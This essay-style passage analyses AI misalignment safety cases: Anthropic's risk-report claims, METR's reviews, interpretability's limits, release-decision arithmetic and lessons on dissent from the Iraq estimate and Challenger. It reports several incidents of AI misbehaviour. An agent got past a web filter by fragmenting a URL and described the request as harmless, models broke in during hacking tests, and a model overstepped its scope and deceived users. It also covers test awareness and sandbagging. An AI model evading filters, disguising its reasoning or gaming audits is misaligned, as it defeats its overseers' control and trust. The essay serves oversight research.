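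Another weakness of Claim 5 is that its argument about reversible harm from internal use depends on four uncertain steps. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would likely need several attempts, many of them would likely happen where monitors are running, the monitors would likely detect at least one, and the company would then likely stop the harm. Each step assumes the one before, so the probabilities multiply. If each step is 80% likely, the probability that all four hold is 41%. Each step must be at least about 84% likely for that probability to exceed 50%, and 95% each gives 81%.

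thezvi doubts the detection step in particular, because Anthropic failed to notice its models' break-ins during hacking tests until it searched old transcripts. thezvi also points out that the company already detects and tolerates some misaligned behaviour. An early attempt at something worse might look like one more familiar case.

### Where internal evidence enters

Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, defines a model's internal computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. Anthropic adds that this understanding might require interpretability tools that do not yet exist. A model could therefore be misaligned under this definition even if its answers looked harmless.

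However, the evidence is mostly behavioural. None of the eight claims is about interpretability findings, and no heading in the misalignment section mentions interpretability. By contrast, Anthropic's February report had a separate subsection on exploratory interpretability investigations. Internal evidence appears mainly in three places in the August argument.

Anthropic supports Claim 1 with tests showing that its models are poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing when to misbehave. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and do badly on purpose, which makes the argument circular. thezvi thinks the evidence from natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, gives some reassurance on this point. Interpretability acts here as a check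 on behavioural tests, but the reassurance is modest because in earlier experiments the autoencoders missed evaluation awareness even when the model had openly expressed it.

Internal evidence plays the same role in the alignment assessment under Claim 3. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the assessment, and it tested Mythos 5 with the model's representations of that awareness inhibited. thezvi accepts the conclusion about pervasive misalignment but not all of the reasoning. thezvi argues that a dangerously misaligned model would be much more likely than an average model to behave differently when tested, so experiments on apparently sound models could understate the problem.

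The remaining use concerns misalignment that Anthropic already knows about. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), describes an experiment from the risk report. A Mythos 5 agent had to extract data from a public web page, but its rules forbade internet access. After the system blocked its first attempt, the agent made a second request with the web address split into fragments, which got past the filter. In its reasoning log, the agent described this request as a harmless test of the connection. Anthropic decoded the agent's activations with a natural language autoencoder and concluded that the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

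In this case, the internal evidence confirmed what the fragments already suggested, but it has a larger effect on Claim 1. Anthropic relies heavily on models' written reasoning to detect bad intentions, and here that reasoning made a deliberate evasion look innocent. This is an undercutting defeater, though a limited one, because a monitor checking the agent's actions could still have caught the evasion. According to thezvi, the same risk report also discloses that the models' reasoning was exposed to pressure from graders in some training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good.

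### Defeaters that arrived later

The risk report covers events up to 15 July 2026. When Anthropic published it in August, the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks during the UK AISI hacking tests. Anthropic had already lost some confidence in one of the arguments for Claim 3 after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

In its assessment of its own models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This is evidence against the assumption that the alignment assessment would find a serious problem. It weakens Claim 4 more than Claim 3, because Claim 3 is about misalignment that appears nearly everywhere, and the misconduct appeared in a narrow set of situations, mostly faulty hacking exercises.

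Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for this kind of behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests partly resolve the doubt about whether the company would catch the same failure again, but not whether it would catch a kind of failure nobody has thought of. thezvi makes a similar point about the eight pathways in Claim 7. Success against listed dangers is evidence about unlisted ones only if the company did not design its defences with the list in mind.

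One way to address the wider doubt would be to run the old audit, without the new tests, on models with flaws the auditors don't know about, and count how many flaws it catches. The test set would also have to include models without flaws.

### METR's October review

In October METR published its review of the misalignment section. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for the models Anthropic had in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

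The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, so the low rating is weak evidence. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which counts directly against Claim 5.

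Anthropic and METR reached nearly the same verdict for different reasons. Anthropic relies mainly on its training and safeguards working, and if they do, some of the reassurance carries over to the next model. METR's reason is that the models can't yet do enough damage, which is reassuring only until a more capable model arrives. A company that adopted this reason would need to watch the relevant capabilities closely and rebuild its argument before they improved. Anthropic's argument also depends partly on limited capabilities, since Claim 1 is about a limit on what models can do and part of Claim 4 is that they would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe.

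Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they did not test the models or examine the underlying data. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion. Reviewers who see only a company's own account can find gaps in the argument but are poorly placed to confirm that the evidence is accurate, so the review's criticism is better supported than its agreement.

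They had accepted the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November on a different part of the same report, shows the contrast. For that review, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material affected the findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had drawn on material besides the report itself.

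### How much weight can interpretability bear?

In August the internal evidence was secondary. People disagree about whether it could ever be the primary evidence for the main claim, and two essays from spring 2025 set out the positions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that researchers might eventually be able to examine a model much as doctors use an MRI scan, with a high chance of revealing tendencies to lie, seek power or break under manipulation. He bet strongly that the field would get there within five to ten years, but worried that AI would advance faster, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He also wanted interpretability kept somewhat separate from training so that it could serve as an independent test of the model. For the same reason, a company shouldn't keep retraining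 a model just to make a probe stop flagging it.

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has professional reasons to praise the methods he has spent years on, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) he argues against relying on them to rule out deception. His main objection is that the tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and the dangerous part could be in what they missed. Showing that a model contains no deception anywhere is much harder than finding one example. Nanda does not think behavioural tests can provide high reliability either, and recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect layers.

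*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that Nanda and his colleagues have since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now prefer to start from a specific safety problem, try simple methods first and measure whether the work helps. Nanda also co-wrote the paper with Smith and Chughtai on the shortage of reliable examples for testing deception detectors. That shortage makes the objection harder to answer, because developers can't show that a detector has a high detection rate if nobody can label the test cases.

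Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, still treats interpretability as important, alongside training in good values, monitoring and legislation. Amodei says it is particularly valuable because understanding how a model works might let people predict what it would do in situations they can't test. Cotra reports that by September Amodei was among the industry leaders who wanted to slow AI development soon. This fits the worry from 2025 that interpretability might not be ready in time.

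The two disagree more about how reliable interpretability tools can become than about how reliable they are today. The reliability a tool needs depends on its role in the safety case. For example, suppose a tool catches only 30% of flawed models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. If a company starts with a 10% probability that its model is flawed, an alarm raises that probability to 77%, but the absence of an alarm lowers it only to about 7%. The tool can therefore provide strong defeaters but almost no evidence that the model is safe.

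A tool with a 5% false alarm rate would have to catch about 91% of flawed models for the absence of an alarm to lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to 1%. In AuditBench, the best set of tools found 58% of the planted flaws without using internal evidence. The FAR.AI probe caught 94% of one model's false denials, with a 3% false alarm rate, so Nanda's objection may not hold for every narrow question. But those researchers had planted the lie themselves and knew what to ask the model. Until a developer can show a similar detection rate for flaws that nobody planted, it has good reason to withhold a claim of honesty after an alarm, but little reason to base one on the absence of an alarm.

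## Choosing between release, limited release, delay and stopping

The company in the opening case can't yet claim that its model is honest, but it still has to decide what to do with it. A simple rule from decision theory is that the more harm a flawed model could do, the lower the chance of a flaw must be to justify releasing it.

### A threshold for release

Suppose releasing a sound model gains *B*, releasing a flawed one loses *L*, and holding the model back gains and loses nothing. *B* covers benefits to users as well as the company's revenue, and *L* covers harm to anyone. If the probability of a flaw is *p*, the expected gain from release is

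(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

This is positive only when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The company calculated 8.5% if a flawed model would not recognise the behavioural audit and 17% if it would. The choice between release, limited release, delay and stopping depends on *L*.

| Loss from releasing a flawed model | Highest acceptable probability of a flaw | Decision at 8.5% | Decision at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
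| 4*B* | 20% | Release | Release |
| 9*B* | 10% | Release | Hold |
| 20*B* | 4.8% | Hold | Hold |

If *L* is 9*B*, the decision to release depends on who is right about test recognition. Releasing the model gains 0.15*B* on average if the risk is 8.5%, and loses 0.70*B* if it is 17%. The dispute affects the decision only if *L* is between about 5 and 11 times *B*. Nobody can measure *L* precisely, but executives may well agree that it is more than 11 times *B*. In that case they should hold the model back, whoever is right about the audit.

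### What another test is worth

A test is worth running only if a possible result would change the decision. Suppose the company puts the probability that the model is flawed at 17% and *L* = 9*B*, so it plans to hold. A test that catches 40% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones would raise that probability to 45% if it flagged the model and lower it to 12% if it didn't. The company would hold in both cases, so the test wouldn't help with this decision, even though it is informative.

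A better test catches 70% of flawed models and also wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 170 are flawed and 830 are sound. The test clears 51 of the flawed models and 747 of the sound ones, so a clear result lowers the probability of a flaw to 51/798, or 6.4%, and the company can release. Averaged over all 1,000 models, the test is worth

0.747*B* − 0.051 × 9*B* = 0.29*B*,

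before the cost of delay. The calculation assumes that the new test doesn't share its errors with the earlier ones.

| Starting probability | Probability after a clear result | Value of the test if *L* = 9*B* | Value if *L* = 20*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 3.0% | 0.44*B* | 0.31*B* |
| 17% | 6.4% | 0.29*B* | Nothing |

At 8.5% and *L* = 9*B*, the company would release without the test, but the test is worth more than it is at 17%. Being below the threshold therefore doesn't by itself justify releasing today.

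A test can be worth running even if it probably won't change the decision. Suppose a very strict test flags 98% of flawed models and 76% of sound ones. If the model starts with a 17% probability of being flawed, the test has an 80% chance of raising an alarm and leaving the company's decision unchanged. But a clear result would lower that probability to under 2%, which makes the test worth about 0.17*B*.

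Settling the dispute over test recognition is worth less than either of these tests. If both answers are about equally likely, the combined probability is 13% and the company holds the release. There is roughly an even chance that settling the dispute would show the true figure to be 8.5%, in which case the company would release and gain only 0.15*B*. The answer is therefore worth about 0.07*B*.

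The benefit lost to delay depends on how long a model stays useful. Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5 after about 22 weeks. If a model's benefits come evenly over that period, each week of delay loses 1/22 of *B*. A two-week version of the 70% test would then still be worth about 0.22*B* at 17%, and the test would be worth running if it took up to eight weeks.

If that test raised an alarm, the probability would rise to 59%. The company would then need three more clear results from equally good, independent tests to get back below 10%. It would probably do better to stop work on this version and find out what went wrong in training.

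### Catastrophic, irreversible and external harm

If a flawed model could cause a catastrophe whose harm is 1,000 times *B*, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Reducing the probability of a flaw from 17% to below that threshold would take five clear results in a row from independent tests that each catch 70% of flawed models, and no developer has five such tests. When the possible harm is this large, more testing can rarely justify release, so the developer has to reduce the harm that a flawed model could do.

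A company can reduce this loss by making sure it can reverse the release. If it could detect a flaw and withdraw the model after losing 2*B* instead of 9*B*, the threshold would rise from 10% to 33%. This works only for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. It also fails if the first bad action does most of the damage. Anthropic's August risk report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately for internal use, which makes sense because its argument about reversible harm depends on a misaligned model needing several attempts.

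By contrast, a company that holds back a sound model by mistake can release it the next month, having lost a few weeks of benefits.

The threshold also changes if the company counts only its own losses. Suppose a flawed model would do 20*B* of damage, of which 5*B* would fall on the company. The threshold is 17% if the company counts only its own losses and 4.8% if it counts everyone's. At an 8.5% probability that the model is flawed, the company would release it even though other people have good reason to want it held back.

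Making companies pay for damage narrows this gap. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that safety regulation is also necessary. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that liability is not enough, because the incentives do not align. One reason is that a company can't pay damages worth more than it owns. Holding only careless companies liable also leaves victims with the cost of accidents that careful companies cause.

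### When the probability is only a range

The company's assessors gave estimates from 2% to 35%, with a central estimate of about 10%, which is the threshold if *L* is 9*B*. If they can say how plausible each value in the range is, they can weight the values by plausibility and apply the rule to the average. The expected gain is linear in *p*, so only the average matters if the company cannot postpone the decision. If it can, a wide range makes another test more attractive, because the result is more likely to move the estimate across the threshold.

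If the assessors can't weight the values, they need another rule. Under a worst-case rule, they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under a regret rule, they choose the option that could fall least far short of the best choice in hindsight. These rules can lead to different decisions. With *L* = 9*B* and a range of 2% to 12%, release gains 0.80*B* at 2% and loses 0.20*B* at 12%. The worst-case rule favors holding, because release might lose something and holding can't. The regret rule favors release, because holding might forgo 0.80*B* while release risks only 0.20*B*.

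Under both rules, the company should hold if the range is 2% to 35%, since release could lose 2.5*B*. The worst-case rule lets the most pessimistic assessor veto a release, while one very optimistic assessor can sway the regret rule. The company should choose its rule before anyone knows the range, or people will choose the rule that gives the answer they want.

### Options between yes and no

Suppose the company could release the model to a small group of vetted customers. This would gain 0.3*B* if the model is sound. If it is flawed, close supervision would limit the loss to *B*, compared with 9*B* for general release.

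| Probability of a flaw | General release | Limited release | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | +0.15*B* | +0.19*B* | 0 |
| 17% | −0.70*B* | +0.08*B* | 0 |

Limited release is the best option at both probabilities, so the company no longer has to settle the dispute over test recognition before it acts. With these figures, general release is best below 8%, limited release between 8% and 23%, and holding above 23%.

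The advantage of limited release depends entirely on the assumption that limiting access cuts the harm proportionally more than the benefit. If 30% of the benefit came with 30% of the harm, the threshold for limited release would be 10%, the same as for general release. A deceptive model could even do more harm per customer under limited release if the vetted customers use it on critical software.

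A staged release starts small and grows if nothing goes wrong. Each stage is a test, so the company can calculate beforehand how large the stage has to be. If a flawed model would do something serious once in 100,000 conversations, and monitoring would catch half of these cases, a stage of 600,000 conversations has a 95% chance of revealing at least one. A stage of 20,000 has only about a 10% chance, so finding no problems at that size is no reason to expand. Staged release would not expose a model that behaves well until it has wide access, however large the stages are.

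The company can also attach conditions to a release, such as keeping the probe running on all traffic or denying the model certain tools. Somebody has to check that these conditions hold, because a safeguard can be off for months without anyone noticing, as happened with Anthropic's filters on contractor traffic.

An expiry date makes permission to use the model lapse after, say, 90 days unless the assessors renew it. Someone then has to justify keeping the model, whereas without an expiry date someone would have to argue for withdrawing it, often against colleagues who have come to depend on it. Expiry dates suit internal use and limited access best, because thousands of customers may have built products on a generally released model by the time its permission runs out.

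Holding back a model still carries risk if staff keep using it, which the simple rule doesn't account for. A company that holds back a model because of a deception alarm should also restrict what the model may do inside the company.

### Deciding in advance what will stop a release

People who have worked on a model for months can find a reason to discount almost any result, especially when the launch date is close. If they agree in advance which results will stop a release, they set the standard without knowing whose plans it will disrupt. Outsiders can also check whether the company kept to it.

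A company that agrees on a rule in advance can also evaluate it before using it. Suppose the rule is to stop whenever the company's probe raises an alarm. With the original 5% prior, and a probe that flags 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, the rule would avoid an average loss of 0.36*B* and give up about 0.10*B* in benefits from sound models. If the company instead stopped a release whenever any of 20 such probes raised an alarm, it would stop most sound models, and staff would soon find a way round the rule.

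Rigid triggers, though, cover only the findings somebody thought of, and a team can easily read the absence of a listed finding as permission to proceed. Few people would have listed a model creating fake accounts to push malicious code. Triggers based on interpretability also go out of date quickly, because a probe threshold set on one model may flag a very different share of conversations on the next. And a team could technically satisfy the rule by retraining the model until the probe stops flagging it.

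Developers can also change the rule. Anthropic (2026) issued three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A revision may well be an improvement, and Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons so that readers can see what changed. But a threshold binds a company less tightly if the company can rewrite it shortly before applying it.

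A workable compromise is to let a trigger pause the release automatically until someone who doesn't run the launch explains in writing why the finding should not count. The company in the opening case could have agreed on the following list before it ran the probe.

| Finding | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm that the model knowingly told a user a serious lie | Stop this version |
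| The probe flags more conversations than 95% of sound models, and no tested explanation accounts for it | No general release; consider limited release |
| Suppressing test awareness makes the model clearly more deceptive | Disregard the clean audit and recalculate |
| The team can't finish the agreed tests in time | Move the launch date |

The same disagreement has come up over government powers. Amodei proposes that the government should be able to block both commercial releases and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary and secretive judgement calls. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, given the present state of risk assessment. The opening case supports this doubt, because reasonable people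 could disagree about the prior, the error rates and *L*, and a different value for any one of these could reverse the decision.

### What the frameworks ask for

Developers' published frameworks mostly use a model's capabilities as triggers. A capability such as writing working cyberattacks is easier to measure than a hidden aim, although a model might underperform on purpose during testing.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI was still using these thresholds in August 2026,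 when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also uses critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case, and an internal governance body must judge it adequate before release. The framework treats misalignment more tentatively and suggests automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard. Under either framework, an alarm from a deception probe would not by itself mean that a model had crossed a threshold, but it could count against a safeguard that relies on the model behaving honestly.

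Anthropic's approach depends more on argument. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is built around risk reports like the one from August. These reports give the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary of version 3.0 by the research organisation GovAI. The company normally makes that decision itself. But if the decision rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to that already posed by other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose the board. Since version 3.2, according to Anthropic, the Trust can also ask for an outside review of a report and approve the choice of reviewers.

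None of the main claims in the August report, which was written under this policy, are about interpretability. So in practice, the policy lets Anthropic decide how much internal evidence to use and how much weight to give it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers should run state-of-the-art evaluations, and evaluators should have access to internal data such as activations where appropriate. This access makes interpretability work possible, but the code doesn't require any particular finding from it. Developers that sign the code define their own criteria for acceptable risk and commit not to proceed if a model doesn't meet them. The code also lists staged access among the possible safeguards.

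### OpenAI stops a version

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its own actions.

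Both evaluations tested behaviour, so the decision didn't depend on reading the model's activations. The decision also shows that a developer can stop a release over misalignment without waiting for the model to reach a capability threshold.

"No worse than its predecessor" is an attractive trigger because nobody has to estimate an absolute probability or agree on *L*. But the predecessor may already be too dangerous, and a more capable model can do more harm with the same rate of bad behaviour. The comparison also works only if both models detect the tests about equally often.

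### Anthropic's November pause

Anthropic has held models back before. Constantin (2026) reports in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* that Amodei said the company held Mythos back for four months. In the essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed three further decisions, which press reports partly conflated.

Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

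The third decision was to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for the company's next model. This is the six-week delay in the headlines. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports a delay from November to January, with an extension if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said that no specific security incident had prompted the delay. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

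None of the reasons quoted in these reports is an interpretability finding. This is unsurprising for the pause on general release, because a weak filter against malicious users is a reason to keep a model from the public whatever its activations show. The limit on internal use fits worries about misalignment better, and the continued testing may have included evidence from the model's internals, but the quoted passage names no result. Amodei does write in the same essay that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

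The value of the training delay depends on what Anthropic does with the time. A forecasting model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that the six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Lifland expects more from Anthropic's trial rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. That rule might delay the main milestones by two to four weeks if Anthropic keeps it up over the coming years. Amodei proposes a legislated wait of 60 to 90 days.

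In the reported passages, Amodei doesn't say what test result would end the pause on general release, or what result in January would show that the training delay had lasted long enough. The company will judge both for itself, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it resumed release or training because the safeguards had improved or because waiting had become too expensive.

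## Recording dissent and using outside reviewers

Employees who think Anthropic has ended a pause too early need a way to record their objections where others can find them later. When US intelligence agencies jointly assessed Iraq's weapons in October 2002, several recorded objections that turned out to be right, but the public version of the assessment left them out.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

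In September 2002, senators preparing to vote on war asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies finished it in about three weeks. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to explain the failure, found that the agencies got almost nothing right except that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

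The nuclear judgement depended mainly on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) agreed with Energy about the tubes but not about the programme as a whole.

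| Question | CIA | Energy | INR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Yes, and this was "compelling evidence" | Probably not | Probably not |
| Was Iraq seeking uranium in Africa? | Gave the reports little weight | Counted the reports as support | Found the claims "highly dubious" |
| Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme? | Yes | Yes | The evidence was inadequate |

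Only INR rejected the main conclusion, so a large majority of agencies supported it. But the government's nuclear experts rejected the CIA's main reason for it, and INR rejected one of Energy's. The rest of the evidence, such as purchases of magnets and machine tools, also had innocent explanations. Listing the disagreements by piece of evidence, instead of by agency, would have shown readers how little of the support was undisputed.

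After the war, investigators concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme since 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. Energy had therefore been right about the tubes but wrong to think Iraq was rebuilding the programme. INR came closest, although it too believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort.

### What readers saw

*Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the declassified summary, shows where the objections were. The Energy Department's objection was in brackets at the end of a bullet point about the tubes. The Air Force's had its own bullet point, which disputed that Iraq was building drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. INR had two paragraphs at the end of the summary, but its doubts about African uranium were in an annex on page 84, 60 pages after the passage they concerned.

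An INR analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that many readers never got beyond the estimate's summary. Another INR analyst disagreed with the judgement on drones but said they didn't join the Air Force's objection because the process moved so fast. Both accounts appear in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report. A missing objection may therefore mean only that someone ran out of time. The committee did not think haste had caused the basic errors. This is plausible, because the agencies had been arguing about the tubes since 2001.

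The public version was much worse. It omitted the objections from Energy, INR and the Air Force, along with the confidence levels, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). Officials also deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, which made opinions read as facts. They told Senate staff they had done this for style, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Nobody could say who had added a reference to possible biological attacks on the United States.

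Part of the explanation may be that the public paper did not begin as a summary of the estimate. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados found a draft from July 2002, two months before senators insisted on an estimate. Later documents also omitted objections. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the CIA left INR's doubts about African uranium out of its analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration that December.

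Congress responded in 2004 with a law that created a Director of National Intelligence, who is responsible for checking the quality of analysis and making sure agencies consider alternative explanations. Directive 203, which also contains the likelihood scale, now directs analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. An AI company could apply the same rule to every version of a risk assessment, including the one-page summary for executives and the announcement for customers.

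### Who has to prove what

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

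Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been asked to prove the launch was unsafe, when a contractor normally had to prove it was safe. The presidential commission on the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objection.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, and temperature seemed to matter little because some of those flights were in warm weather. The commission also counted the flights without damage, and found that all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300.

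In 2002, by contrast, analysts in effect required proof that Iraq did *not* have banned weapons, the WMD Commission found. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the analysts called this a cover story, so they counted even contrary evidence as support for their theory.

An AI company can avoid both mistakes by separating its estimate from its decision. When assessors estimate the probability that a model is deceptive, they should give evidence the same weight whichever way it points. The burden of proof applies when the company decides whether to release the model. If the threshold for release is 10%, the people who want a general release have to show that the probability is lower.

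A dissenter can make the same mistake as the analysts. Someone convinced that a model is deceptive may dismiss every clean audit because the model must have recognised that it was being audited. That might be true, but the dissenter should be able to name a result that would count against it.

### NASA's process for formal dissent

NASA strengthened its procedures after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Under its rules for space flight projects, people who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write a joint memo setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. A more senior manager answers in writing, and the answer becomes part of the project's record. The dissenter can appeal up to NASA's head.

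The joint memo is the most useful part for an AI company because the two sides have to find out exactly where they disagree to write it. The appeal also prevents a repeat of the 1986 Challenger launch, when the engineers' objection never reached the people who made the final decision.

Dissenters don't always win under such a process. Before a shuttle flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because foam might break off the fuel tank. They did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Michael Griffin, NASA's head, approved the launch and publicly explained why. The shuttle returned safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable.

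### Does dissent improve judgement?

Experiments suggest that sincere disagreement helps groups more than assigned disagreement does. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members all preferred the same option tended to look for information that supported it. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the group's choice.

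In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers likewise found that sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas than devil's advocates did. People may find it easier to dismiss an argument if they know the speaker doesn't believe it.

Neither result shows that the groups reached more accurate conclusions. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, a 2006 paper by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, reports a direct test with 135 groups of three choosing among four job candidates. Each member had different information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups that agreed on a wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the best one, but groups that disagreed found it more often, even when no member had initially favored that candidate.

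A dissenter can therefore be useful even when wrong, because disagreement makes people share what they know. The exercises that showed this were short and had a known answer, so they may overstate the benefit for a release decision. But at a company with a probe alarm, information is indeed spread among people. The researcher who trained the probe, the colleague who ran the autoencoder and the people who designed the audit each know weaknesses that the others don't. The company should first ask each of them privately for an estimate. If they all agree, appointing a devil's advocate is a reasonable fallback.

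### Two reviews of Anthropic's pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, is a trial version of the safety argument the company expected to need for more capable models. It concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released it with two reviews, one by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR. They did not accept every criticism, and chose to publish without waiting for everyone to agree.

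Both groups of reviewers accepted the report's conclusion, but the internal team objected to some of its framings, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot. METR listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. The other two concerned what a model could hide, including its awareness of being tested.

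Anthropic (2025) argued that a model could fake good behaviour only if it recognised tests reliably across hundreds of simulated situations without ever revealing this in its written reasoning. Opus 4 seemed too unreliable to do this. It showed signs of recognising a test in about 5% of audit conversations, and its behaviour changed little in those conversations.

METR replied that recognising a test may be a simple skill that a model can learn in training and use without writing anything down. If so, Opus 4's trouble with long, complex tasks is weak evidence that it couldn't recognise tests in this way, and the 5% figure could miss most of its awareness of being tested. METR also gave less weight to the auditing games in which investigators had found planted flaws, because those flaws were broad and easy to trigger.

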